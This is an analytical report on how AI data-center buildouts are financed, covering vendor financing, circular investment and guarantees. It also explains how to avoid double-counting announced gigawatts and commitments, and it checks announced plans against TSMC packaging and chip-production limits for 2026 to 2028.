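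Epoch AI describes a larger deal for Anthropic, in which investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a vehicle called AI XPV Platform. The vehicle is buying more than 1 GW of TPU systems and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest on the vehicle's debt and gradually repay it. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and it must then cover any remaining losses on that part of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

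The other $4.5 billion has no support from Broadcom, and its holders are repaid only after the other investors. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part. Broadcom's promise lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, because part of that difference compensates investors for being repaid last.

The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and they expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. For a forecaster, these payments are much better evidence of how many chips have been delivered than the original $34.5 billion commitment.

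### What a $10 billion investment buys

Nvidia's September 2025 letter with OpenAI implied that Nvidia would invest $10 billion in OpenAI for every gigawatt OpenAI built. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power, with about two-thirds of that cost going to IT equipment.

| | 1 GW | 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power infrastructure | $13 billion | $130 billion |
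| Chips, servers, networking and other IT equipment | $28 billion | $280 billion |
| Total cost | $41 billion | $410 billion |
| Seller's investment | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Money the buyer must find elsewhere | $31 billion | $310 billion |

The seller funds 24% of the total cost, equal to 36% of the equipment cost. For every dollar it puts in, the buyer needs about three more from its own revenue, other shareholders, landlords or lenders. Costs may be higher with newer chips. Cahn cites an Nvidia estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt for data centers with its Vera Rubin systems. At that price the seller's share falls to 17% to 20%, and the buyer has to find $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

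If the seller supplied all the equipment, it would receive $28 billion in revenue on an investment of $10 billion, and the remaining $18 billion would have to come from other sources. In practice, some of the revenue would go to other equipment makers. This circular financing cannot sustain itself, because the seller's full $100 billion investment would pay for only about 2.4 GW of the planned 10 GW, even if the customer spent all of it on the campus.

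Cahn describes vendor financing as a way of lowering prices to stimulate demand. The size of the price cut depends on what happens to the value of the shares the seller receives. The seller has effectively given a 36% discount on the equipment if the shares become worthless, and no discount if they keep their value, because it has then exchanged cash for something worth the same amount.

Guarantees let a supplier support much more construction for the same initial outlay, because lenders provide the money and the guarantor pays only if something goes wrong. Broadcom did not have to provide $30 billion in cash for Anthropic's TPUs, though it could eventually lose almost that much. The size of a guarantee therefore cannot simply go into the table as a contribution to the cost.

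### How much demand does a financed sale show?

A sale that the seller helped pay for is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary sale, because the customer might otherwise have bought less. An investor who looks only at the supplier's revenue could therefore overestimate how much customers would buy without help. The sale can still be genuine. Smith contrasts vendor financing with "round-tripping", an illegal practice in which two companies secretly agree to buy things such as advertising from each other. Both report more revenue without making any profit, and investors may think they are growing. The deals described above are public, and the customer receives hardware it can use.

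Circular relationships are common in AI. *Circular relationships among AI firms*, an October 2026 BIS bulletin by Frost, Kansal and colleagues, examined 1,246 AI firms and found 972 investment relationships between them from 2021 to 2025. Deals with another AI firm among the investors made up 55.2% of investment in AI firms by value. In 46.4% of these deals by value, an investor also had a commercial relationship with the firm it invested in. Together, these figures suggest that about a quarter of the investment in AI firms came through deals where an AI investor had both kinds of relationship with the firm.

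The one-quarter figure probably overstates how much of the money is circular. Frost and colleagues count a relationship as circular if the two firms traded at any time in the five years, even if the trade had nothing to do with the investment. They also count the full value of a funding round as circular even if only one of several investors is a supplier or customer. Only 16.1% of AI-to-AI investments were circular by number of deals, so larger deals were more likely to be circular. They found that the investor was also the supplier in 64% of the circular relationships, as in Nvidia's investments in its customers.

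A supplier might be a sensible investor because it can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, often before outside lenders can. An investment by Google in Anthropic might therefore be good evidence that Anthropic's demand for computing is real. But a supplier also profits from its sales to the customer, so it has reason to invest in a customer that an independent investor would reject.

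Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks the demand is mostly circular. *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)* (Zitron, 2026) uses SB Energy, the SoftBank-owned developer of the Ohio campus, as its main example. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the company in January 2026. Nvidia has agreed to invest $3 billion, half of it when SB Energy goes public. OpenAI is also the customer for 99.4% of the capacity SB Energy has under construction, and Nvidia will supply the chips for the Ohio site. SB Energy reported a $439 billion backlog of contracted revenue, but its data center business took in $653,000 in the first half of 2026. It expects 97% of the backlog to arrive more than four years from now, and it needs to spend $178 billion on construction first.

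Zitron is right that this backlog is little evidence of demand beyond OpenAI. He has also cited analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If so, sales across much of the industry depend on whether these two companies can pay their bills. The two labs' own customers then matter much more than how many suppliers report strong sales.

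Those customers have been spending much more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. This revenue is the best evidence against the claim that money only circulates between sellers and the buyers they finance, because it comes from businesses and individuals who use the models. ING's technology strategist, Jan Frederik Slijkerman, told DW that genuine demand appears to support the investment cycle as a whole, even if some companies disappoint. He sees the deals as a strategic way for each side to expand its market and rejects the description "financial engineering".

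But revenue would have to grow much more to cover the planned capacity. Cahn estimates that each gigawatt costs $40 billion and assumes that the company using the compute earns a gross margin of 50%. That company would need about $80 billion of revenue over the life of each gigawatt, or $800 billion for 10 GW. Cahn argued in October 2025 that end customers were not yet funding the supply chain, and that suppliers were paying for the buildout in the hope that customers would come later. Anthropic's growth since then shows that many did come, but there may still not be enough for every announced site.

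Cahn wrote that debt investors were unwilling to bet on data center demand 15 years ahead and wanted a creditworthy company to back their loans. *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), from the Communications Society of the engineering association IEEE, made a related criticism of Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion with large capital providers. It argued that projects with proven cash flows and durable collateral would not need Nvidia's direct involvement to get loans.

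The Anthropic TPU deal offers some evidence for both sides. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, which shows they were willing to take some risk on Anthropic itself, but this was only 13% of the debt. Broadcom's backing may still matter less than that small share suggests. If the interest rate on the $24 billion of debt paying 5.75% were 2.75 percentage points higher, the debt would cost about $660 million more a year at first, or less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Anthropic could probably afford that, but it is less clear that investors would have lent so much without Broadcom's backing at any reasonable rate.

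### Why supplier money can still speed up construction

Seller-financed deals can be strong evidence of chip supply even when they are weak evidence of demand. Forecasters of training compute mainly need to know whether the chips will exist, and a subsidized chip can perform as many operations as any other. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It points to nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

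Besides the debt for TPUs, project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. That is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The project therefore has funding for most of the buildings and for more than 1 GW of chips, whereas many announcements cover only one of the two.

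How much a structure helps depends on when the money becomes available.

| Structure | When the support takes effect | How it helps delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a customer | When the supplier invests, often before construction | Gives the customer cash, but not always for a particular site |
| Warrants | After the customer deploys chips | Encourages further purchases, but does not pay for the first ones |
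| Promise to buy unused capacity | After the capacity is running and other customers don't take it | Makes it easier to borrow for chips and buildings |
| Lease guarantee | Usually when the lease begins | Makes construction loans easier to get, but does not cover unfinished buildings |
| Residual value guarantee | When the tenant leaves | Allows long loans despite short leases |
| Chip-leasing vehicle | In stages, as the equipment arrives | Pays for the chips directly |
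| Loan secured on chips | When the borrower buys the chips, or later if it already owns them | Pays for chips, or frees up money for more |

Chip-leasing vehicles that are already paying out money are the strongest evidence of near-term compute, while warrants are the weakest because the buyer still has to pay first. Zitron stresses that Nvidia's Ohio guarantee does not cover anything SB Energy fails to build, though it can still help SB Energy borrow.

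Plans to repeat a deal deserve less confidence than the deal itself. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe their completed $35 billion financing, which covers more than 1 GW, as the first transaction in a platform for more than 20 GW through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips alone for 20 GW would cost about $700 billion. The later capacity depends on deals that investors have not yet made.

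### When the same companies support many projects

Vendor financing can make each project more likely to succeed while making it more likely that many will fail together. Google supports the leases for Anthropic's capacity at the five Fluidstack sites and in Hawesville, about 1.8 GW of IT power in all. Broadcom supports most of the debt for TPUs that will go into the Fluidstack sites. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google could face claims for the buildings at the same time as Broadcom faced claims for the chips. Nvidia is also exposed, through up to $105 billion of guarantees for OpenAI's leases and $36 billion of promises to buy any capacity that goes unsold.

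If ten 1 GW projects each have an 80% chance of opening on time, the expected total is 8 GW. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that fewer than 5 GW will open on time is about 0.6%. If all ten depend on one company and succeed or fail together, the expected total is still 8 GW, but there is a 20% chance that none will open on time. Real projects fall between these extremes, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will get the average right but make the range far too narrow.

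According to Fortune (2026), the BIS warned in its annual report that if hyperscalers cut spending sharply, contractors, chipmakers, AI labs and private lenders would all lose revenue at once. The BIS also said that companies disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and that some may have pledged the same asset more than once. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, *Financial Times* columnist Rana Foroohar (2026) raised the possibility of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsing like a Jenga tower.

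High debt would make a downturn worse. Van Nieuwerburgh's September paper finds that the new financing structures transform risk without eliminating it, and can make investors' exposures more correlated and harder to see. At a project with 90% debt, such as Hyperion, a 10% fall in cash flow could wipe out the owners' equity. Xu Chao of Wallstreetcn reported that figure from a Brookings podcast about the paper, along with an estimate that investors had lent about $1.4 trillion through related structures. Banks held about half of that debt, so losses could reach them even if the hyperscalers' balance sheets looked healthy.

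Slijkerman does not expect these connections to cause a systemic crisis, because companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are financially very strong. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, agreed that this reduces near-term risks and told DW that rising interest rates worry him more. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise wrote in his March draft that it was premature to conclude that the sector poses a systemic risk.

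Nvidia's more specific defense of its Ohio guarantee is that another tenant could replace OpenAI. This is plausible if OpenAI has problems of its own while demand for compute remains high. It would be much less reassuring if demand fell everywhere, because other tenants would be cutting back too. Van Nieuwerburgh also warns that hyperscalers could respond to lower demand by moving work from leased data centers to their own. The guarantee would then cost Nvidia the most when its chip sales were already falling.

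### Which claims data could settle

Critics and defenders often disagree about facts that companies could publish. Chicago Booth considers vendor financing among the least transparent parts of the market and says nobody can measure it reliably. The table lists evidence that would help resolve these disagreements.

| Claim | Useful data | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| End users can pay for the compute | Labs' revenue from their own customers, compared with their computing bills | Fast revenue growth, but much larger spending plans |
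| Suppliers fund only a small part of their sales | Sales to customers that the supplier has invested in or guaranteed | No reliable total |
| Lenders believe in the projects themselves | The amount and interest rate of debt without supplier support | $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs, at 8.5% |
| Supplier finance speeds up delivery | Loan releases and opening dates, compared with similar sites that had no support | Anthropic's equipment has begun to arrive; Ohio should open from 2028 |
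| Another tenant would take over an empty site | Time to find a new tenant, and the new rent | Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, while demand was strong |
| One failure would spread to many projects | Each guarantor's total exposure, by customer and site | Large known exposures, but no complete map |

It would be especially useful if Nvidia reported what share of its revenue comes from companies it has invested in or guaranteed, including purchases they make through cloud providers. Most of Nvidia's sales would be ordinary evidence of demand if that share were small, but Zitron's case would be much stronger if it were large and rising faster than the labs' own revenue.

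Within a few years, forecasters will be able to settle some of the argument about delivery by checking when projects opened. The claim that projects could fail together is harder to test, because a guarantor can look safe until someone calls on its guarantees. Van Nieuwerburgh recommends fuller disclosure of lease options and residual value guarantees, which would let forecasters identify, before a downturn, which projects depend on the same company.

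## Adding up announcements without counting capacity twice

Several companies can announce the same data center, as happened at Abilene, so a forecaster who adds up the press releases can count one gigawatt four times. The table shows roughly how one gigawatt of IT power could appear in each company's announcements.

| Company | What it announces | Approximate size | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
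| AI lab | A compute plan | 1 GW | |
| Cloud company | Contract backlog (signed sales it has yet to deliver) | $67 billion over 5 years | OpenAI's deal with Oracle |
| Landlord | A lease | $47 billion over 20 years | TeraWulf's leases in Hawesville |
| Chipmaker and other equipment suppliers | Orders | $26 billion | Epoch AI's estimate for servers and networking |

The dollar figures add up to $140 billion, but the gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Most of the excess comes from counting the same money again each time it passes from one company to the next. The lab pays the cloud company, which uses part of that money to pay the landlord and the chipmaker.

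### OpenAI's 40.5 gigawatts

In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for 10 GW with Nvidia, 6 GW with AMD, 10 GW with the chip company Broadcom and 4.5 GW with Oracle. It also had a 10 GW target for Stargate, its US data center program with Oracle and SoftBank. These add up to 40.5 GW, well above the 30 GW needed to run every AI chip sold worldwide through 2025. The plans ranged from a letter of intent to signed contracts, but even if OpenAI carried out all of them, it would get less than 40.5 GW because some of them count the same capacity.

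| Announcement | Gigawatts | What it covers | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 | Chips | Some would go into Stargate sites |
| AMD | 6 | Chips | Some could go into Stargate sites |
| Broadcom | 10 | Chips that OpenAI helped design | Some could go into Stargate sites |
| Oracle | 4.5 | Data centers with chips installed | Part of Stargate |
| Stargate target | 10 | Data centers with chips installed | Includes Oracle's 4.5 GW |

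The Oracle deal is the clearest duplicate. The two companies announced it in July 2025 as additional capacity for Stargate, so it counts toward the 10 GW target. Removing it from the total leaves 36 GW.

Stargate also overlaps with the chip deals, because its buildings can house chips from those deals. If all of Stargate's chips came from the three chip deals, the total would fall to 26 GW. The overlap is probably only partial, since Oracle was installing Nvidia chips at Abilene before Nvidia and OpenAI signed their letter of intent. When they announced the letter, the companies said their plan would complement OpenAI's work with Oracle, SoftBank and other Stargate partners, which could mean either extra capacity or chips for sites already announced.

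The three chip deals are harder to combine. The same gigawatt of electricity can't power both a gigawatt of Nvidia chips and a gigawatt of AMD chips, so the deals appear to describe separate capacity. But OpenAI may have arranged for more chips than it expected to install so that it could choose between suppliers later. In that case, some of the chips would be alternatives for the same sites, and the total could be as low as Stargate's 10 GW. Chips from a late delivery could also replace older ones in the same building.

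The five announcements therefore describe between 10 and 36 GW of distinct capacity, and 26 GW is the most natural reading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late October 2025 that the company had commitments of about 30 GW, which is within this range but may include deals with other suppliers.

By late September 2025, the Stargate partners had named sites for nearly 7 GW, far less than the capacity announced in the chip deals. If those deals covered 26 GW and Stargate could house 10 GW of that, the other 16 GW of chips still needed sites. The gap is larger if Stargate's 10 GW target refers to facility power and the chip deals refer to IT power, because 10 GW of facility power supports only 7.1 to 8.3 GW of IT power.

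Adding later announcements to earlier ones can also count capacity twice. The 8 GW campus in Ohio plus the 10 GW in Nvidia's original letter gives 18 GW, but Nvidia itself put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW, or 16 GW with the Ohio option.

### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

Dollar totals can also count the same capacity more than once. In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve estimated that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $3 trillion of obligations that did not appear on their balance sheets as debt. This included over $1 trillion of leases that had not started and over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*).

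The Fed did not publish a breakdown by company. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings, using the reporting date closest to June 30, and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of obligation | Amount | Share of total | Largest amount at one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases yet to start | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft, $329 billion |
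| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | 4% | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Fed governor Michael Barr described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value". "Potential maximum" means the total includes the most a company could owe, even if it will probably owe less. For Meta's Louisiana campus, for example, the total includes both the rent and the residual value guarantee in full, although Meta does not consider payments under the guarantee probable.

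"Nominal" means undiscounted, so a dollar due in 20 years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total. At a 6% interest rate, a company could cover those payments by setting aside about $11.5 billion today. This is one reason the Fed cautions against comparing the $3 trillion with ordinary debt.

Guarantees are a small part of the total because these companies mostly rent buildings and order equipment for themselves. The June figures exclude Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus, which it signed in August. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that including it would raise guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total. The June share would fall to 2.3% if Alphabet's $43.8 billion of support for data center companies were not classified as guarantees.

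Each item in the $3 trillion is a separate legal promise, so the Fed is not counting any debt twice. But a forecaster who converted the total into data centers would count some capacity several times. Nvidia's supply commitments cover parts and manufacturing, a cloud company's purchase commitments can include the finished chips, and its leases cover the buildings where it will install them. Guarantees add no capacity, because they support buildings or equipment that someone else is already paying for.

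Adding the AI labs' promises to the Fed's total would cause more double counting. Anthropic's contracts with Google, for instance, help pay for chips and buildings that Google has itself promised to buy or rent.

Nvidia's part of the total has grown quickly. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the results that Nvidia filed on November 17. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at a combined $540 billion. The $150 billion difference is close to the sum of the Ohio guarantee and Nvidia's $36 billion of promises to buy unsold capacity, so these probably account for most of it. Readers can check the breakdown in Nvidia's full quarterly report, which is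 due by December 4.

With the new supply figure and the Ohio guarantee, Cape Fear Advisors' total would be about $3.4 trillion, though the other six companies' figures would still be from around June.

The 40% rise in Nvidia's supply commitments does not imply 40% more chips, because component prices have also risen. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. If the price of the specialized memory in AI chips rose as much, the components for an unchanged chip would cost about 27% more.

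### What Anthropic's $900.9 billion buys

Anthropic's filings for its initial public offering describe its commitments in unusual detail. Kahn (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*) counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the first version, released on October 26, 2026, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. An amendment a week later gave a total of $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The total rose to $900.9 billion on November 10.

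Anthropic may have signed some of the $145 billion in new contracts before the first of those weeks. It had left the total blank in October, and the amendment included contracts it had signed after September 30. A forecaster should treat the three figures as successive counts of largely the same contracts.

The payments run until 2045. The schedule below is based on EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) and on the assumption that the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 includes the payments due in the first 12 months.

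| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Spreading the total evenly would give about $47 billion a year, far too little for the late 2020s. The drop after 2030 occurs because many of Anthropic's current contracts end in the 2030s and it has not yet signed their replacements, not because Anthropic is forecast to need less compute.

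The contracts also differ in how much Anthropic must pay. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum spending of $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, which Anthropic owes even if it uses less capacity. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If either gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay less than $22 billion for the months from December 2026 onward.

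These four amounts, three minimums and one maximum, add up to $389.9 billion. Kahn gives this total as the least Anthropic has pledged to the four companies, but including a maximum could make it too high. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but left this out of its October table of commitments. A filed total can therefore include capacity a lab may never pay for and leave out capacity it plans to buy.

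The amendment raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion, which brings the combined minimum for the three cloud companies to $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes this total as a floor under the companies' backlogs, so forecasters should not add it to the backlogs the companies report. Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, so construction delays would also delay the payments.

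Suppliers' investments in Anthropic can also be double-counted. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic can spend that money on contracts already in its total, so the $15 billion is not a further purchase of compute.

Even after removing duplicates, a forecaster can't reliably convert dollars into gigawatts, because the price of using one gigawatt for a year varies widely between deals. OpenAI valued its Oracle agreement at more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 GW, while Matsuoka puts the rent for Colossus 1 at about $1.25 billion a month for roughly 300 MW.

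| Deal | What the price covers | Cost per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf's leases in Hawesville | Buildings, without AI chips | $2.4 billion |
| OpenAI's deal with Oracle | Data centers with chips | $13 billion |
| Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 | An existing data center with chips | $50 billion |

The $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months would pay for 5.3 GW at the Oracle price but only 1.4 GW at the Colossus 1 price. If all of it went to buildings like those in Hawesville, it would cover nearly 30 GW of space with no chips inside. Anthropic's actual commitments are a mixture of all three kinds of deal.

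Part of the difference comes from how far ahead a lab buys. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations so that it could still pay its bills if demand fell short. If Anthropic still plans this way, it will have to buy more compute at short notice when it grows fast, and its long-term commitments will understate the compute it uses.

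Anthropic's full $900.9 billion is poorly suited to estimating capacity because the payments are not construction costs, and they last long enough for operators to replace the chips several times. Dividing it by the $38 billion cost of building a gigawatt would give about 24 GW, roughly the capacity of all AI chips sold through 2025. Other companies' totals are even less suitable for this calculation. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes energy and content as well as equipment.

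### Counting each gigawatt once

A forecaster can avoid most double counting by keeping a list of sites instead of a list of announcements:

1. Give each site its own row, with separate rows for phases that open in different years.
2. Convert its capacity to IT power, or record a range if the announcement is unclear.
3. Name the company that will use the compute. The owner, landlord, chip supplier and guarantor belong in the notes on that row.
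4. Enter the year when the capacity should start running.
5. Check each new announcement against the existing rows by comparing the location, partners, size and dates. If it matches one, update that row. Add a new row only for a new site or an expansion.
6. Keep chips without a known site in a separate group, and estimate how many could go into sites already on the list.
7. Add up the rows by user and year. If one company takes over another's capacity, change the user and leave the world total alone.

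Part of such a list for OpenAI might look like this:

| Site | Year | IT power | Announcements that belong to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Running in November 2026 | 0.8 GW | Part of Stargate, Oracle's contract, Crusoe's development deal, Nvidia's chip sales |
| Pike County, Ohio, guaranteed part | 2028 to 2030 | 4.25 GW | SB Energy's leases, Nvidia's guarantee, part of Nvidia's 12 GW count |
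| Pike County, Ohio, remaining part | No firm date | 3.75 GW | Nvidia's option to support more leases |
| No known site | Unknown | Unknown | Any AMD, Broadcom or Nvidia chips not yet matched to a site |

If OpenAI later announces that AMD chips will go into a new building in Texas, the forecaster should move that capacity from the last row to a new one and not add it to the 6 GW in the original AMD deal.

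## Checking announcements against chip production

Even when each gigawatt is counted only once, announced deals can require more chips than the industry can make. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips outside China, including Nvidia's and Google's. Its output and that of a few memory makers limit how many gigawatts of new data centers companies can fill with chips in a year.

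### From wafer to chip

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer, and the factory then cuts it into rectangles called dies. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The logic die, which does the calculations, can be no larger than about 850 mm², according to Epoch AI. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer.

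Memory makers separately stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy. The memory has to sit next to the logic, so TSMC mounts both on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell package has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and Nvidia can't finish the chip if any of these parts is missing.

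### Where output is limited

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But it has grown quickly. According to equipment makers quoted in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (Eastmoney, 2026), TSMC could package a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. It had planned 110,000 for the end of 2026 but was on course to pass 130,000. The target for 2027 is about 200,000, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) is more cautious and projects 260,000 in 2028.

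Most of these figures come from suppliers and analysts, who revise them often. For example, the investment bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that in July TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers. Some of the 2027 expansion could therefore come late.

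TSMC's most advanced logic capacity was also in short supply. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple held most of the advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit had recently obtained more. Nvidia's Rubin chips use one of TSMC's 3-nanometer processes, so Nvidia has to compete for 3-nanometer wafers with phone makers as well as other AI chip designers.

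The memory shortage may take longer to fix. Matsuoka expects new factories to make a real difference only in 2027 and 2028, and the leadership of SK hynix, a major HBM maker, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers have already moved most of their wafer capacity to HBM and server memory, so they have less left to take from phones and PCs.

Lithography sets the upper limit on chip production. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, assumes there will be around 700 EUV lithography machines by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. From 2026 onward, those machines could make enough chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute if they made nothing else, or 390 to 430 GW if they spent half their time on AI chips. The paper forecasts about 370 GW of AI compute in 2031, including the 30 GW that existed at the start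 of 2026. The new 340 GW would use around 40% of what the machines could theoretically make. Lithography therefore doesn't rule the forecast out, but AI would need a very large share of the world's most advanced chip production.

### From packaging wafers to gigawatts

Packaging capacity is the easiest of these limits to convert into gigawatts. For 2027, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If TSMC expands steadily between the year-end figures above, it can package about 1.58 million wafers from July 2026 to June 2027. Allowing roughly six months to build the servers and install them, these are the chips that can start running in 2027.
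2. Two full-size logic dies and eight memory stacks take up roughly 2,800 mm², so about 16 Blackwell-sized packages fit on a wafer. More than 98% of packages work, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. That gives 24.7 million chips.
3. At the GB200's 2,090 watts of IT power per chip, they could fill 52 GW.

Future packages will be larger, so fewer will fit on a wafer, but each will draw more power. The biggest that TSMC offers in 2026 covers 5.5 times the area of the largest single die, and only about 10 fit on a wafer. Nvidia expects about 1.5 million chips to fill the 4.25 GW Ohio site, or 2,833 watts each, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. With those figures, the same wafers would yield 15.4 million chips, enough to fill 44 GW. The number of chips falls by more than a third, but the gigawatts fall by only 15%,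 so a forecaster can make this estimate without knowing exactly which chips TSMC will package.

Epoch AI's sales data give a rough check for 2026. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips this year, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents. These chips would need 12 to 17 GW of IT power. Depending on their size, they would also use 43% to 69% of the available packaging, a plausible share for TSMC's largest AI customer. The estimate also suggests that the lower projection of the world's AI compute, 42 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, is too low, because Nvidia's chips alone would raise the total sold from 20 million to 43 million.

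Chip designers can get around the CoWoS limit by turning to Intel or to specialist packaging companies. In 2027 and 2028, though, actual output will probably be well below the packaging limit, because TSMC also packages chips that use less power than Nvidia's, and memory or logic wafers may run out first.

### Announced gigawatts against the limit

Nobody publishes a complete list of announced gigawatts by year, but a partial one is enough to show where the pressure comes. The table includes four groups of plans, with all figures converted to IT power:

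- OpenAI's chip deals, at 26 GW after removing likely duplicates, spread evenly from 2026 to 2030.
- The Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 GW through 2028, with 1 GW arriving by mid-2027 and the rest spread evenly after that.
- Projects in Europe, which Europe 2031 expects to grow from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031.
- Gigawatt-scale projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. These add up to almost 24 GW, again spread evenly from 2026 to 2030.

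The table takes likely chip output from Europe 2031's forecast, in which annual growth slows from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031. If growth slows steadily, chip production would add about 36, 44 and 54 GW of facility power in the three years.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers available | 870,000 | 1.58 million | 2.39 million |
| Most that packaging allows | 24–29 GW | 44–52 GW | 66–78 GW |
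| Likely output | 28 GW | 34 GW | 42 GW |
| The four groups of plans | 9 GW | 19 GW | 25 GW |
| Left for everyone else | 19 GW | 15 GW | 17 GW |

"Everyone else" includes Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceXAI and all of China. If the four groups got everything they planned, these other buyers would have to install about a fifth less in 2027 than in 2026, but most of them intend to install more. Announcements therefore first exceed likely output in 2027, and the shortage continues into 2028. They do not exceed the packaging limit in any of the three years. The result depends on how the plans are spread over time. Some plans may also overlap, since OpenAI could put its chips in one of the foreign projects.

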